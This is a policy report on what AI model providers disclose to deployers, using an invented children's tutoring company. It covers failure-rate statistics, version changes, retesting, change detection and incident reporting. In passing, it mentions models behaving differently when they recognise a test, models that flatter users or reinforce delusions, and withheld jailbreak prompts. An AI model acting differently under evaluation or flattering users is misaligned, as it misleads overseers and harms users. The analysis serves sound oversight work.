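The field on uses helps a company decide whether to build on the model. It should separate uses that the provider forbids, uses where the model did badly in tests, and uses that nobody has tested. A company would drop its plan in the first case, add safeguards in the second, and run its own tests in the third. For example, Google's ban on using Gemini in products for children does not make clear whether the model did badly in tests of that use or Google never tested it.

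Providers can fairly object that they cannot foresee every use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), another NIST draft, lists this among the main difficulties, because customers can put a general-purpose model into systems its developer never considered. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, face the same difficulty because whether an AI system is fair depends on where people use it. They therefore specify what information each side should gather, rather than prescribing fair outcomes in advance. Providers would study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply, while deployers would disclose information about their users and test the system in its real setting.

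Raman and colleagues argue for this division of work without testing it, but it suits safety too. A provider can't test the tutor, but it can test its model for a few common sectors, such as children's education and health advice, and list the rest as untested. Providers can expect deployers to build products for children. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend listing limitations when the provider knows of a use that "someone would likely attempt" and that does not suit the model, which is a sensible threshold. A sector test won't match any product exactly, so the tutoring company would still have to run its own tests, but it would start with a test result for children's education.

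### How the provider tested the model

A failure rate is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. Fable 5.1's child-safety results in long conversations, for instance, depended heavily on whether it had the claude.ai instruction. The entry should therefore state the instruction, the language, the number of messages, the tools the model could use and whether the server filters were on. A company can then see which tests it has to repeat. If the provider tested in English without tools, and the tutor works in Spanish and searches the web, the company needs to run its own tests in Spanish and with web search.

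The provider also has to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second adds every answer that is not a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. None of these works well when a child mentions hurting herself, because a flat refusal would pass under all three, while a kind answer that directed her to an adult could fail under the second and third.

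Developers also differ in what they count as one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers had published. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and made 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Putting all three counts into the same formula would give a meaningless result. NIST is working on common methods, but says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

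Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a good template for these results in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. The template has separate rows for direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role play, harm that builds up over several messages, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to defeat safeguards. In each row, the provider describes what the model did, for example "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". Below the rows, the provider enters the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model graded the answers.

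### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a provider reports that its model gave no bad answers in 300 tests of risky requests from children. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A model that fails one time in 100 would therefore pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. Setting the chance at exactly 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

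1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or 0.99%.

In the invented example, children send the tutor 50,000 risky requests a month, or 200,000 in four months. At a failure rate of 0.99%, the model would answer about 2,000 of them badly, before the company's filter catches any. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out 2,000.

| Test result | Observed rate | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) | Bad answers in 200,000 requests at that rate |
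|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 30 | 0% | 9.5% | 19,000 |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 2,000 |
| 3 failures in 300 | 1% | 2.6% | 5,100 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0% | 0.10% | 200 |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives almost the same limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Doctors have long faced the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical paper that urged them to report an upper limit in such cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to AI systems that learn by trial and error, and calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

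The tutoring company can use the number of trials to decide how good its filter has to be. Suppose it wants no more than 100 bad answers a month to reach children. If its filter catches 90% of bad answers, it can accept a model that fails 2% of the time, and 149 trials without a failure would support that. If the filter catches only 60%, the model's failure rate has to be below 0.5%, which takes 598 trials without a failure. A provider can afford to run that many for each major sector, though long conversations cost more to test than single requests.

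The calculation works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) raises the harder problem that a model may follow one strategy throughout if it recognises a test, in which case extra prompts add little information. Tests of single messages also don't resemble long chats.

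Providers should publish failure counts, because a rounded percentage can hide a failure. One failure in 300 is 0.33%, which rounds to 0%. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, uses a better format. It reports 13 failures in 360 safety cases, or 3.61%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. In one comparison, a setup designed to adapt to users failed 6 times in 72 (8.3%), and the ordinary setup failed once in 72 (1.4%). A deployer who saw only the percentages would probably choose the ordinary setup, but *PresenceBench* does not conclude that it is better, because chance could explain the difference. Amironesei and Dunietz make confidence intervals optional, but there is a good case for requiring them, since they take almost no extra work once the provider has run the tests.

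### Safeguards on each route

A deployer also needs to know which of the provider's safeguards will protect its own product, so that it can build or buy the missing ones. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers explain how their safeguards apply across different distribution channels. Amironesei and Dunietz leave this out. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters, and explain that NIST has found no principled way to include some surrounding components without documenting the whole system. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when NIST circulated an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Even before NIST settles the definition, a provider could list each safeguard and state whether it applies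 to its own API, to resellers and to downloaded weights.

The field on settings helps a company choose limits for its product. Long conversations, fine-tuning, web search and replaced instructions can all weaken a safeguard. A toymaker, for example, could use the field to set a maximum chat length. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to document "factors affecting safe and secure use", which describes this field fairly well.

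The provider should report how much each safeguard helps if deployers must add it themselves. A company would take the advice to "use a child-safety instruction" more seriously if it learned that 12 of 150 long conversations failed with the instruction and 33 of 150 failed without it (invented figures). Wan and colleagues check whether providers offer documentation for responsible use, but the existence of documentation doesn't show whether its advice works.

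A list of weaknesses could help people who want to exploit them. BSA (2024), a software trade group, warned NIST that detailed information about training data could give "a roadmap to bad actors", and that publishing test results could also raise concerns. Disclosing a phrase that switches off a model's refusals would be dangerous, so a provider should keep it secret. Disclosing that refusals weaken in long chats is much less dangerous, because an attacker can discover that by continuing a chat. A toymaker with no safety staff may never find out otherwise.

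Providers can therefore disclose what they tested, the conditions and the failure rate, while withholding the prompts that defeat the safeguards. Outsiders can't repeat the test without those prompts, so an independent tester should see them and confirm the figures.

### Who should see the details?

A provider can keep some details from the public and still share them with selected groups through tiered access. Anyone could read a short disclosure, customers could get more detailed results and examples of failures, and only independent testers and regulators would see the attack prompts.

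The tutoring company could use the examples to test its filter before it switches models. Even a small collection would help, within limits. If the provider shares 12 failed conversations and the filter catches all of them, the filter's true detection rate could still be as low as

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

BSA accepts that different audiences should get different information, and suggests that companies use contracts and industry templates to share what they would not publish. Amironesei and Dunietz also allow tiered access but prefer as few steps and approvals as possible, which matters for small companies. If customers have to negotiate a contract to see the detailed results, many toymakers will never see them. If they only need to open a developer account, the results are barely confidential, since almost anyone can open one. The public page should therefore include everything a small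 deployer needs to avoid serious harm, and the customer tier should hold material for fine adjustments.

Trade secrets are the other main reason for withholding information. BSA argues that companies are entitled to protect them even from business customers, and that test results may be irrelevant if the provider has since fixed the problem. The first argument is strong for training data and methods, which competitors could copy, but weak for failure rates, because a competitor can buy access to the model and measure them, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did. The second argument is a reason to publish results for the version on sale. Four months after BSA's submission, the U.S. AI Safety Institute still recommended in its second draft that providers share test results in as much detail as public safety allows.

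### A completed disclosure for the tutor

The disclosure below is for an imaginary model, Q-3, and every figure in it is invented.

| Field | The provider's entry | What the tutoring company does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Q-3 of 1 December 2026, with server filter 12 | Requests this dated version, not "q-latest" |
| Intended and unsuitable uses | Suitable for homework help from age 7 with the safeguards below. Unsuitable as a companion for children, because it often agrees to be their best friend | Goes ahead, and instructs the model to keep to schoolwork |
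| Test conditions | English; simulated users aged 7 to 11; provider's child-safety instruction; no tools; server filter off; human graders | Repeats the tests with its own instruction |
| Failure rates | Single requests: 0 of 300 (true rate could be 1%). Conversations of 50 messages: 12 of 150, or 8% (true rate could be almost 13%) | Chooses a filter that reads whole conversations |
| Provider's safeguards by route | Self-harm filter runs on the provider's API, but not through resellers or on downloaded weights | Stays on the API |
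| Settings that weaken them | More than 50 messages, web search, fine-tuning | Ends chats after 30 messages and leaves search off |
| Safeguards to add | Child-safety instruction (without it, 33 of 150 long conversations failed); filter on answers; alerts to an adult | Builds all three |
| Unknown or withheld | Not tested: Spanish. Withheld: prompts that defeat the self-harm filter | Tests in Spanish before selling the tutor to Spanish-speaking schools |

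The last row separates what was not tested from results that were withheld, as CISA asks SBOM authors to do. Chae and colleagues include tick boxes for "known unknowns", such as behaviour across languages, but no separate box for withheld results.

Even a good disclosure may go unread. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory notices, such as privacy policies and nutrition labels, often fail to inform the people they are meant for. They reply that model cards have more technically capable readers. That is true of a bank's compliance team, but much less so of a toymaker that signed up for an API in a few minutes. Even expert readers may ignore warnings, as doctors do when they override most of the alerts they see.

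In their own survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how many safety terms its documentation contained. Developers choosing a model apparently don't favour well-documented ones, which gives some reason for concern. About 75% of the models had safety-specific fields, but that figure may be too high because the search terms included words as general as "capabilities" and "availability".

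A short summary in a fixed order, like a drug label, would deal with part of the problem. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing one version for people and another that software can read. The tutoring company's software could then automatically block a Spanish release while the Spanish entry was marked "not tested". The full system card would remain available for anyone who wanted the evidence behind an entry. A summary leaves out detail, and the provider chooses what to omit, so the fields have to be fixed in advance.

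### What the existing proposals include

Nobody has yet proposed all eight fields together. The table compares five proposals, including *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, which gives different advice for different kinds of model and release. Its column shows the advice for specialised models with open weights.

| Field | Partnership on AI | U.S. AI Safety Institute | BSA | Amironesei and Dunietz | Chae and colleagues |
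|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | No | No | Name and dates | Yes | Yes |
| Intended and unsuitable uses | Intended uses and limitations | No | Yes | Yes; unsuitable uses optional | Yes |
| Test conditions | Methods and criteria | Methods | Test data only | Methods | Yes |
| Failure rates and number of trials | Results | Results | No | Results; uncertainty optional | By scenario, with size of test set |
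| Safeguards by route | No | Yes | No | No | Open weights only |
| Settings that weaken them | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Safeguards to add | Yes | Yes, against misuse | No | No | Yes |
| Unknown or withheld | Gaps in testing | No | No | No | Unknown only |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft is strongest on the disclosure fields that differ between access routes, but it covers only deliberate misuse. A provider could follow it fully without testing how the model responds to a lonely child who wants an AI tutor to be her best friend, because she isn't misusing the model.

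BSA lists 14 items that a provider should give the companies building on its model. They include known limitations and a contact for reporting problems, but no test results. BSA's members include OpenAI and its customer HubSpot, so the list is probably close to what providers and their business customers could both accept without pressure. Apart from the limitations, the list would give the tutoring company little more than the EU's standard form does.

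In Chae and colleagues' template, providers list the earlier models that generated a model's training data or graded its answers, but numerical safety benchmarks are optional. This makes sense for downloadable models, because developers often retrain them and the original scores may no longer apply. A company using a hosted model can't retrain it so freely, and would learn more from its failure rate than from a list of the earlier models used to develop it. Raman and colleagues point out that researchers still know little about how development choices affect fairness in use, which is another reason to measure behaviour directly.

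The NIST draft may be the quickest way to get all eight fields, despite its gaps. Amironesei and Dunietz allow any organisation to write a "profile", which adapts the template to a sector by adding fields or making optional ones compulsory. Makers of school software could write a profile for children's products, requiring disclosure of the ages tested, conversation length, number of trials and a list of safeguards by route. The standard and any profiles would be voluntary, and the details may still change, because NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be final.

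## How should deployers learn that a model has changed?

A release disclosure describes one version of a model, so the tutoring company also needs to know about later changes early enough to retest. Providers now mainly tell customers when old versions will stop working.

### What a fixed version number covers

A deployer can "pin" a model by requesting one exact version instead of a general name. Pinning protects the deployer from only some of the changes that can affect an application whose own code stays the same.

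| What changes | How it reaches the application | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a general name | The provider points the name at a newer version | Yes |
| The provider's filters | The provider updates them on its servers | No |
| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | The provider picks a new default | Only if the pinned version includes the setting, or the deployer sets it |
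| The serving system that runs the model | New software, hardware or routing, or a fault | No |
| Availability | The provider retires the version and the deployer has to move | No |

The risk of missing a change is most obvious when a deployer calls a model by a general name. According to Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*, an auto-updated alias switches to each new stable version. Similarly, "chatgpt-4o-latest" changed along with ChatGPT when an update made GPT-4o flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested whether chatbots reinforce delusions, found that behaviour through the same OpenAI interface changed dramatically between mid-August and early October.

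The behaviour of a pinned version can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an ID such as "claude-sonnet-5" fixes the model's weights and configuration, but Anthropic may still update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic expects these updates to cause only "minor differences" in behaviour.

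Changes in a model's behavior are sometimes large. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same moral dilemmas in June and August, under the same model ID. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. It also began refusing two veterinary dilemmas. One measure of bias roughly halved while another stayed the same to three decimal places, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The study found no notice from Anthropic and could not identify the cause.

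Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, under the same dated identifier, the model still favoured graduates of elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly. A third test five weeks later gave almost the same figure as the second, so the drop is less likely to be random variation.

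A provider can also redirect a model name that looks fixed to a different model. Facchini found that Google had begun answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's *model versions*, which covers its cloud platform, says that requests for a retired model typically return an error, which is inconvenient but which the deployer notices.

### Notice periods at four companies

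OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish retirement terms. Microsoft's *model retirements* covers the models it hosts for cloud customers, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers the platforms Anthropic runs itself. A developers' forum thread in which mijoharas took part quotes a note from Google's deprecations page.

| Company | Notice before retirement | How customers find out |
|---|---|---|
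| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialised variants; previews may get about 2 weeks | Email, web page and a "shutdown_date" field that software can read |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Web page, and email to customers using the model on Anthropic's own API |
| Google | "Advance notice" of the exact date, with no number of days; listed dates are the earliest possible | Web page and changelog |
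| Microsoft | A retirement date 18 months after launch, and an overlap with the replacement | A field that software can read |

Providers can give less notice than their policies promise. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice instead of the six in its policy. OpenAI's page gives no safety reason for the shorter period. Facchini could check two promised notice periods against what happened, and in both cases the provider gave less notice than promised. Google gave nine weeks' notice for its Imagen 4 image models, according to the copy of its changelog in Tech Dev Notes (2026).

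Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. A company that sells to schools would lose two or three weeks of that to the Christmas holidays.

Customers of resellers may get less time. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 on that data platform, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, normally gives 14 days but may adjust this to fit the provider's schedule.

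These terms cover how long a version will be available. In them, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to tell customers when a server filter changes or when a replacement model refuses different requests. Safety appears mainly as a reason for shorter notice, which OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to give. The OpenAI email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* lists models and shutdown dates and mentions newer alternatives. OpenAI advises customers who are migrating to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost.

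A forced move can easily affect safety, though. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Some of the earlier refusals may have been unnecessary, but a tutoring company that had relied on them would need to know about the change.

Switching to a replacement model is harder for companies that have fine-tuned the old one. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform. A tutoring company that had trained GPT-4.1 on its fractions lessons could not simply repeat the training on the replacement.

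### Downloaded weights

A company that runs its own copy of a model avoids the provider's updates and retirements, but it still has to control its own serving software. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) ran one set of weights in nine configurations and found that changing only the batch size (the number of requests processed together) changed the model's most likely next word on 1.0% of prompts. Most of these changes occurred where two words were nearly tied, so many may be harmless, but new serving software is still a reason to retest.

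Learning about faults in models already in use is the bigger problem. If the provider discovers that a published model encourages children to keep secrets, it can release corrected weights, but the old copies stay in use and the provider may have no contact details for the people running them. It should publish a notice that identifies the affected files by their hash, both on the download page and in a public feed that deployers' software can check each day. Sites that host models could also email everyone who downloaded those files while logged in. None of this would reach a toymaker that got its copy from somebody else and never checks the feed.

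A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company has less protection than one that runs the model itself, because the host can change or withdraw it. Snowflake, for example, withdrew OpenAI's two open-weight models on the same day it withdrew Claude Opus 4. A deployer with the staff and hardware can then download the weights and run the model itself.

### A completed change notice

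A change notice should give deployers enough information to decide whether to retest, and enough time to do it. The example below continues the disclosure for the imaginary model Q-3, again with invented figures.

| Field | The provider's entry | What the tutoring company does |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Q-3 of 2 March 2027 replaces Q-3 of 1 December 2026; server filter and default settings unchanged | Connects the new version to a test copy of the tutor |
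| Results on the same prompts | Children's conversations of 50 messages: 12 of 150 failed before, 27 of 150 fail now | Reads the conversations that newly fail |
| Safeguards to recheck | Filters on answers, because most new failures are promises to keep a child's secret | Adds examples about secrets to its filter tests |
| Severity | Retest before switching | Stays on the December version for now |
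| Overlap | Both versions run until 1 June 2027 | Plans to switch during the Easter holidays |

Running both versions on the same prompts prevents differences in the prompts from affecting the comparison. Suppose 19 of the 150 conversations passed before and fail now, while 4 failed before and pass now. If the update had made no difference, each of those 23 conversations would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur in about one in 400 such comparisons.

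Providers will be tempted to grade their own changes as minor, so the grade should follow a published rule. One workable rule is to grade a change "retest" if a safety result shifts by more than the normal difference between two runs of an unchanged model, or if the provider changes a filter or a default setting. The rule should apply to improvements too, since twice as many bad answers got past the filter with the tutor's "safer" replacement model. Small variations in serving, such as batch size, can happen from one moment to the next, so they would need a notice only if they changed the results.

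Server filters need an overlap period too. The provider could let customers keep the old filter for a month, or offer the new one on a test connection before applying it to everyone.

Facchini recommends that every response include a record of the version that produced it. If the record also covered the filter and default settings, the tutoring company's software could detect a change even when the notice went to a former employee's inbox. The provider would already know these details, so adding them should take little work.

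### Urgent safety fixes

Some changes should not wait for an overlap period. If a fix would cut the tutor's bad answers from 900 a month to 100, delaying it to give 30 days' notice would let about 800 more reach children. The provider should apply such a fix at once, tell deployers the same day and publish the test results within about a week.

An urgent fix can still create new problems. If a provider finds its model describing methods of self-harm, it might make the model refuse any message on the subject. A child who mentions hurting herself would then get a flat refusal instead of being directed to an adult. Deployers should therefore be able to test the old version, without real users, and compare its answers with the new ones. Meanwhile, the tutoring company could send every conversation that mentions self-harm to a teacher.

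If providers can skip the notice period by calling a change "urgent", some will overuse the label. They should have to name the harm that made the change urgent, though they could leave out any prompt that defeats a safeguard, as in a release disclosure.

### How many prompts does a retest need?

Even a good notice cannot cover how a new model version will work with the tutoring company's own instruction and filter, so the company needs to run a fixed set of test prompts through the whole application for each version.

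Suppose bad answers rise from 1% to 3%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). These choices correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 764.

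A slightly more exact formula gives about 770. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Rise in bad answers | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 8% to 18% | 180 |
| 2% to 6% | 380 |
| 1% to 3% | 770 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,800 |

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Comparing them prompt by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed, so 770 may be higher than necessary. But the prompts have to be different questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of most questions and counted each group as one independent item.

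Kaplan also recommends first testing the same version twice, to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The company can use another AI model to mark the answers if it uses the same one for both versions, because a consistent bias will largely cancel out. In Kaplan's experiments on two small models, adding questions improved precision more than a better marker would have.

Tests have to use the same reasoning setting as the tutor. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, with different shares of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered the test questions much like one trained only on correct advice. When reasoning was turned off, the models' behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a fault that its earlier tests had missed.

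Deployers also need to sort test results by subject. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a "compatibility gate" that blocks an update if any category of test falls below its own threshold. They tried 25 programming prompts on several Claude models and found that results were steady for database and login tasks but varied more for tasks with strict output formats. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The trial was small, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge setting the thresholds by intuition.

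Dividing the prompts into categories makes the estimate for each one less precise. If the tutoring company divides 770 prompts among six subjects, each gets about 128, which is enough to reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 8% but not to 3%. The company could give more prompts to the most serious subjects, such as self-harm.

*RADE* (2026) suggests adding a fresh set of prompts at each update and measuring the share of requests whose response type changes, for example from answering to refusing. A change is not necessarily a fault, but it shows staff which answers to read first. This measure cannot detect when a tutor still answers but gives worse advice than before.

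At a 3% failure rate, 770 prompts produce about 23 bad answers. That is too few to estimate precisely what share of bad answers the filter catches, so the company would still benefit from the provider's own examples of failures.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) have made it very cheap to detect that a hosted model has changed. Their method, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the model the letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives to the possible first words, or parts of words, of its reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests.

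Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that the test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word (2025) | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions, in the same comparison | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers, in the same comparison | 0.670 | $146 |
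| Prompts with two nearly tied first words (2026) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The 2025 method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the connections on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its method looks for prompts where the model's first word varies between two options even at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness. A tiny change to the model usually makes one of the two words stop appearing. The paper reports finding such prompts for 78% of the 131 connections tested. But the method needs control of the temperature, and Anthropic removed that setting from its newest API version in October 2026.

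Both methods found changes in real services. The 2025 study monitored 189 connections for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models run by hosting companies. Two hosts declined to give details, and two other companies did not reply. The 2026 study found eight lasting changes among 53 connections in 23 days. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

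These tests don't show whether a change matters. A switch to a new chip could set off the same alarm as a weaker refusal to discuss self-harm. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would produce about 88 a year even if the model never changed. The 2025 study avoided most of these by flagging only very large shifts.

Proving that a provider has substituted another model is even harder. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that a provider's hidden instructions can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag an honest service. Its own test compares which tools the model chooses, and it detected all 630 substitutions tried. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for legitimate differences in how a model is served, but still permits a false alarm rate of up to 10%. A flag with that error rate is enough reason to retest or question the provider, but not to accuse it.

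The tutoring company could run a cheap detector every hour, and run its full set of 770 prompts when the detector raises an alarm or the provider sends a notice. It should also run the full set every few months, because the detector might miss a change in the provider's filters that never affects the first word of the response to a harmless prompt.

### Keeping the work manageable for small deployers

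Comparing two versions of a model costs little in computing but takes a lot of staff time. If a staff member spends one minute on each answer, marking both versions' answers to 770 prompts takes almost 26 hours. An AI marker would reduce that, but staff would still have to write the questions and check a sample of the marks. OpenAI also plans to close its hosted testing tool on 30 November 2026 and is directing customers to another product, which makes testing slightly harder for some of them.

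Deployers could share some of the work of detecting changes. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes community-run observatories that collect models' answers for everyone. One observatory could monitor the most popular models for thousands of deployers, and makers of school software could write a common set of child-safety prompts. Each company would still have to run those prompts through its own product.

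If deployers received too many notices, they would start to ignore them, like the doctors who override most drug alerts. Between June and November 2026, OpenAI issued model retirement notices on eight dates, but the notices on only three of those dates included general text models that a tutor might use. Most of the others were for image or speech models.

Providers should therefore publish every change in a machine-readable form, as CISA recommends for software component lists. They should email a customer only when a change affects a version the customer uses and is graded "retest" or "urgent". A company could also register its sector, so that a toymaker would hear about longer conversations with children but not about computer code. Sorting by sector will miss some relevant changes, because a provider may not realise that training for one purpose has affected another. The tutoring company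 would have to catch those in its periodic retest.

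## What should deployers report back, and to whom?

Retesting finds common faults, but a rare one may not appear until thousands of people have used the application. If an AI tutor does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a retest of 770 conversations has about a 93% chance of missing it (0.9999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.93). Deployers and their users will encounter such a fault first, and the provider will usually learn of it only if somebody sends an incident report, which describes how the model behaved harmfully, or nearly did, in a particular application.

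### Two cases a month or 400

At that rate, a small company whose homework helper handles 20,000 conversations a month would see about two harmful ones. Some months it would see none and some months five, so its staff could easily attribute each case to chance. A provider that pooled reports from 200 such companies would see about 400 cases a month in 4 million conversations.

A change is much easier to detect in the pooled count. Suppose a model update doubles the rate of harm, and the small company investigates whenever it sees six or more cases in a month. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, it would reach six in only about 21% of months after the update. The provider's count would rise from 400 to 800, though it normally varies by only about 20 (the square root of 400) by chance. Even a count of 460 would be hard to dismiss as chance,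 which would produce that many cases in fewer than one month in 500.

Deployers won't report every case, just as doctors don't report most drug reactions. But if a fault caused about 400 cases a month and deployers reported only one in 20, the provider would still receive about 20 reports a month, and a doubling to 40 would stand out. A change in reporting habits is harder to deal with, because a news story about the fault could double the reports even if the model stayed the same.

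Providers also know how much people use their product, which drug regulators often don't. This lets them compare rates. Say 60 of the 200 companies let the model search the web, and those 60 account for 300 of the 400 cases. Their rate is

300 ÷ 1,200,000 = 0.025%,

and the rate at the other 140 companies is

100 ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ 0.0036%,

or about a seventh as high. Investigators would start with web search.

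The provider needs deployers' own figures to calculate incident rates among children. Each deployer should therefore send a monthly total of conversations, even when it has no incidents to report, and explain how it looks for incidents. A deployer may report no incidents because its product is safe or because nobody is checking.

### Who has to report to whom

The EU's detailed reporting rules use the word "provider" for two different companies. The tutoring company is the provider of an AI system, the company that made the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the school is the deployer.

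If the tutor counts as high-risk, *Article 26* of the AI Act (European Commission, online edition) requires the school to monitor it and to report any serious incident immediately to the tutoring company, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the tutoring company does not answer within another 24 hours, the school takes over the company's reporting duties.

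The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the tutoring company to report to the national authority that supervises products on the market. The company can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The model's provider must separately report to the AI Office, but only if its model poses systemic risk.

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
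|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider, then the importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or irreversible damage to critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
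| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or sooner if there is imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | State officials | 72 hours |

None of these rules requires the tutoring company to tell the model's provider, or the provider to warn other deployers. A report from the school goes to the tutoring company and then to a national authority, and may go no further.

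The authorities could fill part of this gap. They have to notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could notice that ten products built on one model had failed in the same way, provided the reports identified the model. But Article 73 does not require the Office to tell the companies concerned about the pattern. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office also supervises most systems whose maker also made the model, so a report of a failure in the provider's own chatbot could go straight to the Office while a report of the same failure in the tutor went to a national authority.

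The Code of Practice comes closest to connecting the tutoring company with the model's provider. According to a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to give downstream developers, users and others clear channels for reporting incidents, and to monitor the press, research papers and incident databases. The tutoring company can therefore report an incident but is not required to. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though its review came before the Commission could enforce the rules, and some of these companies may have had internal procedures.

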